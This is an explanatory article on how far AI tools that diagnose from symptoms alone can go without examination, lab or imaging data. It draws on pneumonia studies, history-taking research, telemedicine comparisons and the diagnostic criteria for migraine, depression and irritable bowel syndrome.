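# Diagnosis by AI from symptoms alone: what can and cannot be inferred without examination, laboratory or imaging data

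## What a diagnosis is made from, and what symptom-only tools lack

AI tools that diagnose from symptoms alone suggest which illness a person may have using only that person's own report, which doctors call the history. The history covers the symptoms and their timing, past illnesses, medicines, and family and social circumstances. These tools lack objective findings, which clinicians get from vital signs such as temperature and breathing rate, physical examination, blood and urine tests, scans and tissue samples.

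Web questionnaires of this kind are older than chatbots, but chatbots have made the practice common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 25% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, though that count also includes questions about lab results, appointments and healthy routines.

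### One patient with a cough and fever

A 47-year-old who has coughed for a week and felt feverish may have pneumonia, an infection of the lung tissue that needs specific treatment, usually antibiotics. Acute bronchitis, an infection of the airways that clears without antibiotics, is more likely. This patient is close to the average participant in a Swiss study by Steurer, Held and colleagues (2011), *A decision aid to rule out pneumonia and reduce unnecessary prescriptions*. Physicians took a standard history from 621 adults with cough and fever, examined them and drew blood. They then X-rayed every patient's chest, including those they would not normally have X-rayed, so the results show how often each finding occurred with pneumonia.

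Of the 621 patients, 127 (20.5%) had pneumonia. That percentage is the pretest probability, the chance of a condition before a given piece of information is known. The chance afterwards is the post-test probability, which was 26% for the Swiss patients who were short of breath. The pretest probability depends heavily on which patients are counted. When van Vugt, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of serum C reactive protein and procalcitonin concentrations*, studied 2,820 adults with acute cough in 12 European countries, only 5% had pneumonia. The Swiss patients all had fever as well, and Steurer and colleagues suspect that their physicians tended to enrol the sicker ones. People who type a cough into a phone at home may differ from both groups.

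The table, calculated from the Swiss counts, gives the share of patients with each finding who turned out to have pneumonia.

| Step | Finding | Patients with it | Pneumonia on X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Cough and fever | 621 | 127 (20.5%) |
| History | Pus-like phlegm | 302 | 62 (20.5%) |
| History | Breathlessness | 223 | 58 (26.0%) |
| History | Blood in the phlegm | 42 | 15 (35.7%) |
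| Examination | Crackles or wheezing | 192 | 48 (25.0%) |
| Examination | Two or more abnormal chest findings in one place | 140 | 56 (40.0%) |
| Examination | Dull sound on tapping the chest | 38 | 25 (65.8%) |
| Blood test | C-reactive protein 10 mg/L or less | 108 | 0 (0%) |
| Blood test | C-reactive protein above 100 mg/L | 134 | 73 (54.5%) |

The history contributes most at the start of diagnosis, when it supplies the candidate conditions. A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms; here it might be acute bronchitis, influenza, then pneumonia. Walker, Hall and Hurst's textbook *Clinical Methods* (1990) describes doctors starting such a list from little more than age, sex and the main complaint. According to the book, the interview and examination generate most of the hypotheses, while laboratory tests mostly confirm or reject them.

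Choosing between the candidates is harder. Breathlessness raises the chance of pneumonia only from 20.5% to 26%, and pus-like phlegm does not change it, because it was equally common (49%) in patients with and without pneumonia. Statisticians measure the strength of a finding by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it occurs in people with the condition than in people without it. Blood in the phlegm is stronger evidence, but 112 of the 127 pneumonia patients had not reported any. *Clinical features for diagnosis of pneumonia among adults in primary care setting*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, similarly found that no single symptom except cough adequately distinguished patients with pneumonia from those without it, and cough probably looked better than it is because most of the studies admitted only people who were coughing.

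The same pooled analysis ranks breathing rate, a vital sign, as one of the two most useful predictors. The Swiss patients averaged 18.6 breaths a minute with pneumonia and 16.6 without, but individuals varied by far more than that difference, so a normal rate does not settle whether a patient has pneumonia. Temperature at the visit averaged 37.7°C with pneumonia and 37.3°C without.

During an examination, the physician taps the patient's chest and listens. A dull note suggests that fluid or solid matter has replaced air. Two thirds of the patients with a dull note had pneumonia, but only 25 of the 127 patients with pneumonia had one. Dullness therefore had a sensitivity of 20%, which is the share of people with a condition whom a test or tool flags. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged, was 97%, because 481 of the 494 patients without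 pneumonia had no dull note. A finding like this is useful evidence of a disease, but its absence does little to rule the disease out.

Doctors combine such findings. In *Diagnosing pneumonia in patients with acute cough*, an analysis of nearly the same European patients, Van Vugt, Verheij and colleagues asked general practitioners, straight after the history and examination, whether they suspected pneumonia. The doctors suspected it in 72 of 2,810 patients and were right in 41. Their suspicion therefore raised the probability of pneumonia from 5% to 57%, while its absence lowered the probability only to about 4%. They missed 99 of the 140 cases, a sensitivity of 29%, though the missed cases tended to be milder. *Community-acquired pneumonia*, a study of X-ray use in family practice, cites a higher sensitivity of 74%, with 84% specificity, for diagnosis by history and examination. Part of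 the gap may come from how readily doctors diagnose pneumonia, since a lower threshold catches more cases but also mislabels more patients who don't have it.

The blood test measures C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation. Its value is clearest when history and examination leave the diagnosis uncertain. Van Vugt, Broekhuizen and colleagues built a formula from six items: breathlessness, the absence of a runny nose, crackles, faint breath sounds, a fast pulse and a measured fever. A patient can report the first two unaided. The formula placed 2,092 of the 2,820 patients in a middle band, where 105 (5%) had pneumonia, the same rate as among all the patients. Adding whether CRP exceeded 30 mg/L moved 957 patients without pneumonia from that band into the low-risk group, but it also moved 27 who had pneumonia. The zero in the Swiss table therefore does not guarantee that a low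 CRP rules out pneumonia. In the European study, 54 of the 140 patients with pneumonia had a CRP below 20 mg/L, a cut-off higher than the Swiss one but still low.

The X-ray comes last, and it settles the diagnosis partly by definition. A reference standard is the diagnosis that testers treat as correct and the method used to establish it. For pneumonia caught outside hospital, *Diagnostic and prognostic accuracy of clinical and laboratory parameters in community-acquired pneumonia* (Müller, Harbarth and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a new shadow on the chest X-ray in someone with recent respiratory symptoms and signs. But X-rays are fallible. *Comparing Sensitivity of Ultrasonography and Plain Chest Radiography in Detection of Pneumonia* cites studies in which plain X-rays detected between 38% and 76% of pneumonias, and treats the CT scan as the standard. Radiologists also disagree about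 what X-rays show. When a second radiologist re-read 1,675 of the European films, the two readings matched on 94% overall, but agreement on which films showed pneumonia was only 49%.

Many patients never reach this last step and receive only a presumptive diagnosis, which a clinician makes without a confirming test. For example, a doctor hears crackles in a feverish patient, writes "pneumonia" and prescribes. European guidelines allow this. According to *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia*, they define "clinical pneumonia" as an acute cough plus an abnormal sound in one part of the chest, breathlessness, fast breathing, or fever for more than four days. A patient could meet that definition through reported symptoms alone. Diagnosing without an X-ray is defensible, since a Cochrane review cited in the family-practice study found no difference in how patients fared with or without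 one. It also has a drawback: the Swiss physicians gave antibiotics to 234 of the 494 patients who did not have pneumonia.

### How the tools turn answers into a list

The oldest kind of tool is the questionnaire, which comes in two designs. One follows rules that its makers wrote or derived from data. The Swiss team's decision aid, for example, rules out pneumonia if CRP is below 10. If CRP is between 11 and 50, the next questions are about breathlessness and daily fever, and two negative answers also rule out pneumonia. A symptom-only questionnaire branches in the same way but can't use CRP, on which the Swiss rule chiefly depends. The other design stores how common each condition is and how often each symptom accompanies it. Each answer raises or lowers the probability of each condition, and the tool ranks the conditions by probability. Both designs can consider only the conditions and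 answers their makers included. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations found diagnostic accuracies of 20% to 40% for traditional symptom checkers.

General chatbots work differently. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, composes its list of possible conditions as it composes any other answer, from patterns it picked up in training. It can name almost any condition in the literature. The ranking usually isn't based on a table of disease frequencies, and a percentage in the reply is generally generated as text rather than calculated. Users lead the conversation, describe their symptoms in their own words and decide what to mention. Some conversations also include objective findings, so a chatbot is not always a symptom-only tool. OpenAI now lets US users connect medical records and lab results to ChatGPT, and 20% of the adults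 in the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues use chatbots to help understand lab results.

In the third kind, an agent built on a language model runs the interview itself before it offers a list. Breda and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of such an agent. The first was close to an ordinary chatbot, since the model (Gemini 2.0 Flash, now dated) was instructed only to keep to health topics. Two versions worked through the questions medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom began, where it is, how bad it is, and what makes it better or worse. One of these asked every question regardless of the answers, while the other could skip irrelevant ones. The remaining two chose their own questions, and one of them showed a provisional list at every turn.

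The usual score for such lists is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. If a patient has pneumonia and the tool lists it fourth, the case counts as a hit for top-5 accuracy and a miss for top-1. Versions that interviewed the user averaged about 28% higher accuracy than the version that let the user lead. The source of the questions mattered less. Accuracy was 77.5% with the medical-school questions and 72.1% with the agent's own, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

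The reference standard for those percentages was the diagnosis that participants said a clinician had given them. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported one. Some of those diagnoses will have been presumptive, so an answer counted as correct for a cough may match the opinion of a doctor who never ordered an X-ray.

Top-k accuracy also does not measure the quality of the advice that comes with the list. A tool can include the correct condition on its list and still undertriage, which means advising less urgent care than the condition requires. For instance, it might list pneumonia but tell a person with pneumonia who is struggling for breath to rest at home and see a doctor next week.

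### Three different reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a tool diagnoses the 47-year-old with bronchitis and doesn't list pneumonia as a possibility, but an X-ray a day later shows pneumonia. The error could have arisen in three places, which people often fail to distinguish when they argue about these tools.

The patient may never have had the decisive information. Patients can't report a dull patch at the base of the lung or a CRP of 140 that no one has measured, however the questions are worded. Sometimes the missing finding would have changed which conditions were considered. *Clinical Methods* describes a woman with swollen legs whose history and examination pointed to no cause. Her doctors tested her urine for signs of a kidney disorder and found none, but they did find sugar, which led them to consider diabetes for the first time. Early in an illness, a telltale symptom or sign may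 not have appeared yet, and then a doctor in the room would miss it too.

The patient may also have had the information and not conveyed it. They may have seen blood in their phlegm once and thought it too minor to mention, or last week's blood result may be unread in a patient portal. The textbook's example is a patient with joint pains who had stopped taking an aspirin-like drug although it helped. The patient mentioned an episode of black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, only when the doctor asked about this. The interviewing agents did better than the user-led chatbot, which is evidence of how much this limit matters, since the participants came from the same pool and the versions differed in how they drew out the story.

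In the remaining case, the conversation contained everything needed, but the tool reasoned badly from it. One form of this is called premature closure, which means settling on an answer before considering the alternatives. Breda and colleagues isolated the reasoning step by having physicians write their own lists of possible diagnoses from transcripts of 517 conversations, the same text the agent had. When only one of the two lists contained the correct diagnosis, it was the agent's about 2.6 times as often as the physician's. Missing information cannot explain that gap, because both worked from the same text. The agent and the physicians did about equally well on conversations where the physicians felt confident, and the agent did better where they did not. However, the physicians could not ask their own questions or examine the patient, so the result applies only to reasoning from a fixed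 text.

A stronger model helps with faulty reasoning, and better questions help with what patients leave out, but measuring CRP requires a blood test. To find which of these problems caused a given error, a tester can change one thing at a time: give the same transcript to another reader, then interview the patient again, then add the objective findings. If pneumonia appears on the list of possible diagnoses only after the objective findings are added, a better model would probably not have found it from the conversation.

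## How much clinicians can diagnose from the history

Medical teachers often tell students that a careful history leads to the diagnosis 80% of the time. Some studies support this, but they are mostly small and old, and the doctors in them had much more information than a symptom-only tool has. If the figure did hold for such tools, the missing objective findings would matter for only about one patient in five, and a good enough tool could be right about the rest.

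### Where the 80 percent comes from

Zander (2022), in *A History of Patient History-Taking*, traced the idea to the physician Robert Platt, who in 1947 reported on 100 of his own patients. Platt wrote down a diagnosis after the history, another after the examination and a third after any tests. The first diagnosis matched the last in 68 patients and was "substantially correct" in six more. Zander found five later, similar studies and calculated an average rate of 75.9% across all six, with individual results from 56% to 88%. That average gives a study of 80 patients as much weight as one of 630. Weighting the studies by number of patients lowers the average to about 66%, because the largest study had the lowest rate.

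Cooke (2012), in *A is for aphorism*, attributes the 80% figure to a study of 80 new patients at a British outpatient clinic, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). The physician first read the letter from the patient's general practitioner (GP) and noted the GP's diagnosis, if there was one. After taking the history, the physician named up to three possible diagnoses and divided ten points among them, and could also give points to "don't know". For a patient with chest pain, the physician might give six points to angina (pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) and four to a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach bulging into the chest). The physician scored the possibilities again after the examination and then ordered tests. Two months later, the team looked up the final diagnosis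 in the case notes.

A team in Salt Lake City repeated the exercise with 80 outpatients in 1992. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (Roshan and Rao, 2000) did the same with 100 patients in India, but left out two who remained undiagnosed even after extensive testing. The table shows the stage at which the doctors in each study reached what became the final diagnosis. The last column gives their average confidence in the correct diagnosis after each of the three stages, on a ten-point scale.

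| Study | Patients | History | Examination | Tests | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hampton and colleagues | 80 | 66 (82.5%) | 7 | 7 | No average given |
| Salt Lake City | 80 | 61 (76%) | 10 | 9 | 7.1, 8.2, 9.3 |
| Roshan and Rao | 98 | 77 (79%) | 8 | 13 | 6.4, 7.6, 9.8 |

The three results are close, and they are decent evidence that doctors usually have the right diagnosis in mind before they examine the patient. But in the two studies that averaged doctors' confidence scores, confidence in the correct diagnosis was about seven out of ten after the history and rose above nine only after the tests.

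### What the doctors knew besides the patient's story

In 37 of Hampton's 80 patients, the clinic's final diagnosis matched the GP's initial one. Cooke remarks that the saying could equally have been "half the diagnosis is in the referral letter". Some of those letters also contained objective findings. Two patients were referred for heart murmurs that the GP had heard through a stethoscope, and another for a lump in the neck. The patients had also been ill for longer by the time they reached the clinic, so their illnesses had had more time to show their typical features.

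The choice of patients also raised the history's share of diagnoses. Another 40 people attended the clinic during the study because their GP had found high blood pressure. Hampton and colleagues reasonably excluded them, since a measurement had already established the diagnosis. But high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a history tends to miss it. If the study had included these 40 as diagnoses that need a measurement, the history's share would have been 66 of 120, or 55%.

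Even the figure of 66 looks slightly high, because it seems to include four patients who had no diagnosis from their GP and still had none two months later. The three stages account for all 80 patients, and the paper lists these four among those whose diagnosis did not change. Without them, the history led to the right diagnosis in 62 of the 80 patients, or 78%.

Doctors in all three studies also saw their patients in person. Zander notes that a history taken in person includes the patient's tone, general appearance and what goes unsaid. A physician who suspects heart failure "from the history" may already have seen swollen ankles and heard the patient stop for breath mid-sentence. None of the studies separated the patient's words from these other cues, so none measured how much doctors could diagnose from the words alone.

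### Agreement is weaker than confirmation

In Hampton's study, the clinic itself made the final diagnosis, and the paper describes no attempt to hide the initial diagnosis from whoever made the final one. An early suspicion tends to influence what a doctor looks for next. Roshan and Rao likewise describe listing the possible diagnoses themselves at every stage. For a condition such as anxiety, which doctors diagnose largely from the patient's account, agreement between the initial and final diagnoses mostly means that the doctors didn't change their minds. Hampton and colleagues also don't state whether a correct second choice counted as a success. If it did, their figure of 66 is closer to top-3 accuracy than to top-1.

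Two of Hampton's patients show why a diagnosis that fits the history still needs checking. From the first patient's history alone, the physician gave a stomach or duodenal ulcer all ten points, and an X-ray taken after the patient swallowed barium, which makes the gut visible, showed the ulcer. The second patient's history and examination also suggested an ulcer, but the barium X-ray was normal and the clinic eventually diagnosed depression. A tally made two months later counts the first case as a success for the history and the second as a failure, but the physician could not have known on the day of the visit which was which.

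The physicians ordered an average of 5.5 tests per patient whether or not they were confident of the diagnosis. When they were confident, 21% of the results were abnormal, compared with 31% when they were not. Much of the work after the history served to rule out alternatives. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter*, a study of how doctors form and discard possible diagnoses, found that examination and urgent laboratory tests suggested few correct diagnoses but did more to eliminate wrong ones. The history-first studies barely count that work, because ruling out a dangerous alternative leaves the leading diagnosis unchanged.

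The examination changed the diagnosis in only six of Hampton's patients, all with suspected or actual disease of the heart or blood vessels. One patient seemed from the history to have heart failure caused by high blood pressure, but had aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Another seemed to have a deep vein clot in the leg, but had an inflamed surface vein and an arthritic knee. Later tests led to the diagnosis of myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in two patients.

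The history is also a better guide to a patient's disease than to the care they need. After the history, Hampton's physicians predicted how the clinic would manage each patient, for example by sending them back to the GP or admitting them to hospital. They were right for 60 of the 80 patients, fewer than they had diagnosed correctly. Test results changed the plan for 14 patients, usually towards less care or a different clinic. How often they predicted management correctly is more relevant than how often they diagnosed correctly to someone using a symptom checker to decide whether to see a doctor.

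### Emergency patients

Hampton and colleagues warned against extending their result beyond non-urgent patients referred by a GP. Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011), in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients*, instead studied 442 adults admitted from an Israeli hospital's emergency department. Their average age was 67, and many had several chronic illnesses. A senior resident took the history, examined each patient, read the old records and looked at the results of basic tests, such as blood tests, a chest X-ray and a heart tracing. The resident then recorded a diagnosis, which stayed sealed, and noted which sources had helped most. The researchers determined the final diagnosis at least a month after the patient went home.

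The resident was right in 80.1% of cases, almost the rate in the old saying, but had far more information. According to a news report on the study in HealthExec's *AIM*, the key to the diagnosis was the history alone in only about 20% of cases, the history plus the examination in roughly another 40%, and the history plus basic tests in 33%.

The drop from about 80% to 20% exaggerates the difference between the two groups of patients because the studies used different methods. Hampton's physicians made a diagnosis before examining the patient, whereas the Israeli resident judged afterwards which information had mattered. A doctor who suspected the right diagnosis from the history might still credit the X-ray that confirmed it. Even so, the Israeli figures don't support expecting an 80% success rate from the history alone in patients sick enough to be hospitalized.

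### Clinicians who work at a distance

Video consultations are closer to diagnosis from symptoms alone, since the clinician can't touch the patient. The largest comparison of video and in-person diagnoses comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine*, Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues (2022) identified 2,393 patients who had a video visit for a new problem, followed by an in-person visit to the same department within 90 days. The two diagnoses matched in 86.9% of cases.

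That figure needs the same scrutiny as Hampton's. The clinicians on video could see the patient, read the referral and consult any earlier results. The clinicians who saw patients in person could read the notes of the video visit, so the second diagnosis was not independent of the first. The sample also includes only patients who came back. Demaerschalk and colleagues suspect that patients with simple problems did not, which would make the true agreement higher. Patients who were misdiagnosed on video and never returned, or went elsewhere, would make it lower.

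Agreement between video and in-person diagnoses was higher when professional judgement alone settled the in-person diagnosis, and lower when it took a physical examination, nerve or brain testing, or a tissue sample. Specialists agreed with the video diagnosis in 88.4% of cases and primary care clinicians in 81.3%. Primary care is the better comparison for a tool that anyone can open, because its patients arrive with complaints that no clinician has yet sorted.

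A smaller study in rural Gujarat, India, had a stricter design. In *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care* (Verma, Buch and colleagues, 2023), 104 patients each saw one doctor in person and consulted another remotely, in random order, within about an hour and a half. Neither doctor knew the other's diagnosis. They agreed on the diagnosis for 74% of patients. The table combines the Mayo and Gujarat results by type of problem.

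| Type of problem | Study | Agreement | What the remote clinician had besides the history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatry and psychology | Demaerschalk and colleagues | 96.0% | Video, records |
| Tumours | Demaerschalk and colleagues | 96.8% | Video, records, possibly a full work-up elsewhere |
| High blood pressure | Verma and colleagues | 20 of 21 | Blood pressure readings from several visits |
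| Diabetes | Verma and colleagues | 14 of 15 | Blood sugar readings from several visits |
| Bones, joints and muscles | Verma and colleagues | 13 of 18 | A nurse's history and examination |
| Ear disease | Demaerschalk and colleagues | 64.7% | Video, records |
| Dizziness, tiredness, general aches | Verma and colleagues | 3 of 10 | A nurse's history and examination |

Psychiatry is the only one of the four best results that depended much on the conversation. Remote doctors did well with high blood pressure and diabetes because a nurse had already measured the patients' blood pressure and blood sugar. The tumour patients had often come to the Mayo Clinic for specialist care and may already have had a diagnosis. A symptom-only tool is likely to score far below 95% if it is used with the same people before anyone has tested them.

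The figure for bones and joints comes from only 18 cases and may be too pessimistic. *Investigating the Use of Telemedicine by Health Care Providers*, which pooled studies of these problems, found that remote and in-person diagnoses agreed in 85.9% of 1,574 patients. The doctors in Gujarat thought vague complaints such as dizziness would have been hard to diagnose in person too, so distance explains only part of the poor result at the bottom of the table.

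The Gujarat study is relevant to typed answers because in most consultations the remote doctor diagnosed from a written case without speaking to anyone. The nurse prepared the case by going through a questionnaire on a phone app and examining the patient. Agreement was 71% for these written cases (60 of 84) and 81% when there was a live call (13 of 16), but with so few calls, the difference could easily be due to chance. In at least 12 of the 27 disagreements, the information the nurse had entered was incomplete or contained mistakes.

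The in-person doctors also found 49 conditions that the patients had not come in about, including anaemia, cataracts and a possible cancer of the gullet. The remote doctor found none of these. The in-person doctors spent more than 20 minutes on each patient, so a busy clinic would have missed many of the conditions too. But no complaint pointed to them, so a tool that starts from the user's complaint is unlikely to detect them.

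Some of the remote doctors' disagreements would have occurred even if they had examined the patients in person, so perfect agreement is the wrong standard for these comparisons. Verma and colleagues cite a study in which two dermatologists who examined the same patients in person agreed on 83.3% of them, and a study of second opinions at the Mayo Clinic in which the second doctor gave a completely different diagnosis in 21% of cases.

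Better equipment does not make remote assessment equal to an in-person examination either. Castillo-Rodenas, Solanas Bacardit and colleagues studied 200 acutely ill children in rural Catalonia in *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model* (2026). A paediatrician assessed each child by video before seeing them in person, while a nurse beside the child operated a camera, a digital stethoscope and a video otoscope, which shows the inside of the ear. The paediatrician could reach a safe diagnosis by video in 129 of the 200 children (64.5%). The paper reports a higher figure, 78.2% agreement, because it excludes 35 children for whom the data were insufficient.

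Success again depended on the complaint. Video was enough for all seven children with eye problems and 20 of the 23 with skin problems, where looking is most of the examination. It was enough for only one of the 11 with stomach or bowel complaints, where the doctor usually has to press on the abdomen. On video, the paediatrician identified only 68% of the respiratory illnesses diagnosed in person. When the two assessments differed for reasons other than the need for a full examination, the paediatrician had nearly always missed something on video rather than raised a false alarm. The same paediatrician made both assessments and remembered the first, so an independent second doctor might well have disagreed more often.

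### When nobody examines the patient

Errors of this kind also happen in ordinary clinics, when a doctor could have examined the patient but did not. Verghese, Charlton and colleagues (2015), in *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*, asked physicians by email and social media to describe such cases, and received 208 that met their criteria. In 63%, the error occurred because the doctor had not done the examination. In most of the others, the doctor had overlooked or misread a sign. The diagnosis was missed or delayed in 76% of the cases, and treatment was absent or late in 42%. Because doctors volunteered these cases, and presumably remembered the striking ones, the percentages do not show how often skipping an examination does harm.

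The cases in Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam* (2016) are most useful as examples of conditions that a plausible history can hide. An 88-year-old who was vomiting had a strangulated hernia, a loop of bowel trapped in the groin with its blood supply cut off. Doctors sent a patient with chest pain for an X-ray study of the heart's arteries and overlooked shingles. A patient labelled asthmatic had a growth in the voice box, and another patient's back pain came from a pressure sore.

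A tool could catch some of these by asking. Patients can look for a rash, a sore or a lump if someone tells them it might explain pain they had attributed to the heart or back. They cannot hear their own heart murmur or reliably feel an enlarged spleen, and both appear repeatedly on the list. Verghese and colleagues estimate that more careful examination of the skin, abdomen, groin and genitals could halve the reported oversights. People may be reluctant to describe these areas or unable to see them.

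### What to expect from typed answers

No clinician in these studies worked from a patient's typed answers alone, so their percentages don't apply directly to a symptom-only tool. Such a tool cannot see the patient and lacks the referral letter and the nurse's measurements, all of which probably helped the clinicians. However, software may diagnose better from the same words than Hampton's physicians did in 1975. The Fitbit study's agent outperformed physicians who read the same transcripts, and researchers have since repeated the history-only test with ChatGPT.

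When someone can describe a non-urgent complaint well, it is reasonable to expect a good tool to list the correct condition near the top more often than not. The evidence does not support expecting the tool's first answer to be correct 80% of the time across everyone who might type in a symptom. Tools should do best where doctors also diagnose by talking, as in much of psychiatry, and worst with abdominal pain, ear disease and vague complaints such as dizziness. They will mostly miss conditions that cause no symptoms.

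The tool will also be unable to identify from the conversation which of its diagnoses an examination would overturn. Hampton's physicians could not distinguish a real ulcer from depression that looked like one in the history. Their diagnoses from the history were right about four times in five, and they still examined every patient and ordered an average of six tests.

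## Sorting conditions by the evidence their diagnosis requires

Developers can work out in advance which diagnoses a conversation could support, because professional bodies publish the diagnostic criteria that doctors use. Some criteria consist almost entirely of things a patient can report. Others include evidence that an interview can't supply, such as a blood result, an X-ray or something a doctor has to see or feel.

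Sorting a condition takes four steps. The first is to find its current diagnostic criteria, which state what must be true before a doctor makes the diagnosis, rather than a list of what people with the condition often feel. The second is to mark each criterion that a patient could report unaided. The third is to check how the criteria combine. If an objective finding is required, a tool that has only symptoms cannot make the diagnosis, but the finding may not matter if it is one option among several. The fourth is to read the clause about other causes, which most criteria for symptom-based conditions contain, and list the questions, examinations and tests needed to satisfy it.

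The evidence a diagnosis requires depends on how its criteria combine. The diabetes criteria in the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) mention thirst, frequent urination and unexplained weight loss, which patients can report, but all four routes to the diagnosis require a blood test. The symptoms only affect how much testing a patient needs.

### Diagnoses that rest mainly on the patient's report

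No blood test or scan shows migraine. Doctors diagnose it using the criteria in the third edition of the International Classification of Headache Disorders (ICHD-3). For migraine without aura (the visual or other disturbances that precede some attacks), a person must have had at least five attacks, each lasting 4 to 72 hours. The headaches must have at least two of four features: pain on one side, a pulsating quality, moderate or severe intensity, and worsening with ordinary activity such as climbing stairs. They must also come with nausea or vomiting, or with sensitivity to both light and sound.

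A patient can report all of that if the tool words its questions carefully. The 4-to-72-hour limit applies to attacks that are untreated or that treatment did not relieve. A badly worded question about duration could therefore wrongly exclude migraine in someone who takes a tablet early and feels well two hours later. If a patient falls asleep with a headache and wakes without it, the attack counts as lasting until they woke.

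The last criterion for migraine without aura is that the headache is "not better accounted for by another ICHD-3 diagnosis." The five-attack minimum has a similar purpose, because the first few migraines can be hard to tell from headaches caused by another disease. ICHD-3's *Probable migraine without aura* covers people who meet all but one of the main criteria and have no better explanation, such as someone with three otherwise typical attacks. A tool can therefore use the official label "probable migraine" for an incomplete case.

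Doctors exclude other causes of headache mostly by asking more questions. They ask whether the pain began suddenly, whether an old pattern has changed, and whether the person has a fever, cancer, a recent head injury or is pregnant. They also ask how many days a month the person takes painkillers, which can themselves cause headaches. A neurological examination is also needed, including a look at the back of the eyes for signs of raised pressure in the skull. Doctors generally order a scan only if something in the history or examination doesn't fit migraine. A typed interview can therefore gather most of the evidence needed to diagnose migraine, but it can't replace the examination.

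Diagnosing major depression also depends on conversation. *Depressive Disorders* (Coryell, 2026) lists the criteria in DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The patient must have had at least five of nine symptoms nearly every day during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven symptoms are a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowing of movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with the patient's life.

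Agitation or slowing, one of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of major depression, counts only if other people can observe it. A tool that counts a typed "I feel slowed down" toward the diagnosis is therefore misapplying the criteria. Many people can still meet the criteria without this symptom, because the diagnosis requires only five symptoms and patients can report the other eight themselves.

The exclusions for depression take more work to check than those for migraine. UpToDate's *DSM 5 TR criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reproduces the requirement that neither a substance nor another illness directly caused the episode. A tool can ask about substances, including alcohol and prescribed medicines such as corticosteroids. It can also ask about past episodes of mania (abnormally high or irritable mood with abnormally high energy), which would point to bipolar disorder, though people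 don't always remember a high period as an illness.

Medical conditions that mimic depression are harder to exclude. An underactive thyroid (hypothyroidism) often causes depressive symptoms. Carlat Psychiatry's *Endocrine Disorders That Can Mimic Depression* (2018) lists fatigue, weight gain and disturbed sleep among the effects, and each can count as one of the nine symptoms used to diagnose depression. A person with hypothyroidism who also feels low and can't concentrate could therefore reach the five needed for a diagnosis. Constipation, dry skin, a hoarse voice and sensitivity to cold would suggest a thyroid problem, but diagnosing it requires blood tests for two hormones, thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) and thyroxine (T4).

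Depression is one of the best candidates for diagnosis by conversation, but it still calls for blood tests and sometimes an examination. Coryell considers laboratory testing necessary to exclude physical causes, and lists a blood count, TSH, electrolytes, vitamin B12 and folate. Parkinson's disease can also resemble depression because it causes a loss of energy and an expressionless face, and excluding it requires a thorough neurological examination. Normal test results make another cause of the symptoms less likely, but they can't confirm depression, because no laboratory finding is specific to it.

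Irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) combines recurrent abdominal symptoms with changed bowel habits, and no established test confirms it. The Rome Foundation, an international group of specialists, issued new criteria, Rome V, in 2026. *What Is New in the Rome V Criteria*, by the foundation's president (Tack, 2026), explains that either pain or discomfort now qualifies, and that the required frequency has fallen from once a week to three times a month. The pain must not be continuous, and it must not be wholly or mainly tied to menstruation, because that pattern can indicate endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. For everyday practice, but not for research, Rome V replaces the frequency and duration thresholds with a requirement that the symptoms bother the patient.

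Patients can report all of these criteria, but the doctor must also be confident that no other disease explains the symptoms, and doctors disagree about how much testing that takes. In *Managing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Challenges of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, Petrov, Lacy and Cangemi (2026) cite a survey in which 70% of UK primary care providers regarded IBS as a diagnosis of exclusion, to be made only after ruling out everything else. Another study found that clinicians who work this way order twice as many tests. Petrov and colleagues instead recommend a positive diagnosis based on typical symptoms, the absence of alarm features, a targeted physical examination and a few tests. To support this approach, they cite evidence that only about 1% of people with IBS symptoms and no alarm features turn out to have a serious disease such as bowel cancer.

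The few tests are still needed despite that reassuring 1%, because people with IBS are six times as likely as the general population to have coeliac disease, in which gluten triggers damage to the gut and causes similar symptoms. For IBS with diarrhoea, *Irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhea* recommends a blood count, CRP, a blood test for coeliac disease and a stool test for calprotectin, a protein that rises when the bowel is inflamed. According to *Recent Trend of Laboratory Tests in Common Gastrointestinal Tract Disorders*, doctors use a calprotectin of 40 micrograms per gram or less to rule out inflammatory bowel disease, and may also test the stool for the parasite *Giardia*. Patients with alarm features such as weight loss, blood in the stool or anaemia need a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. A tool can ask about the first two, but it can't establish anaemia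 without a blood count.

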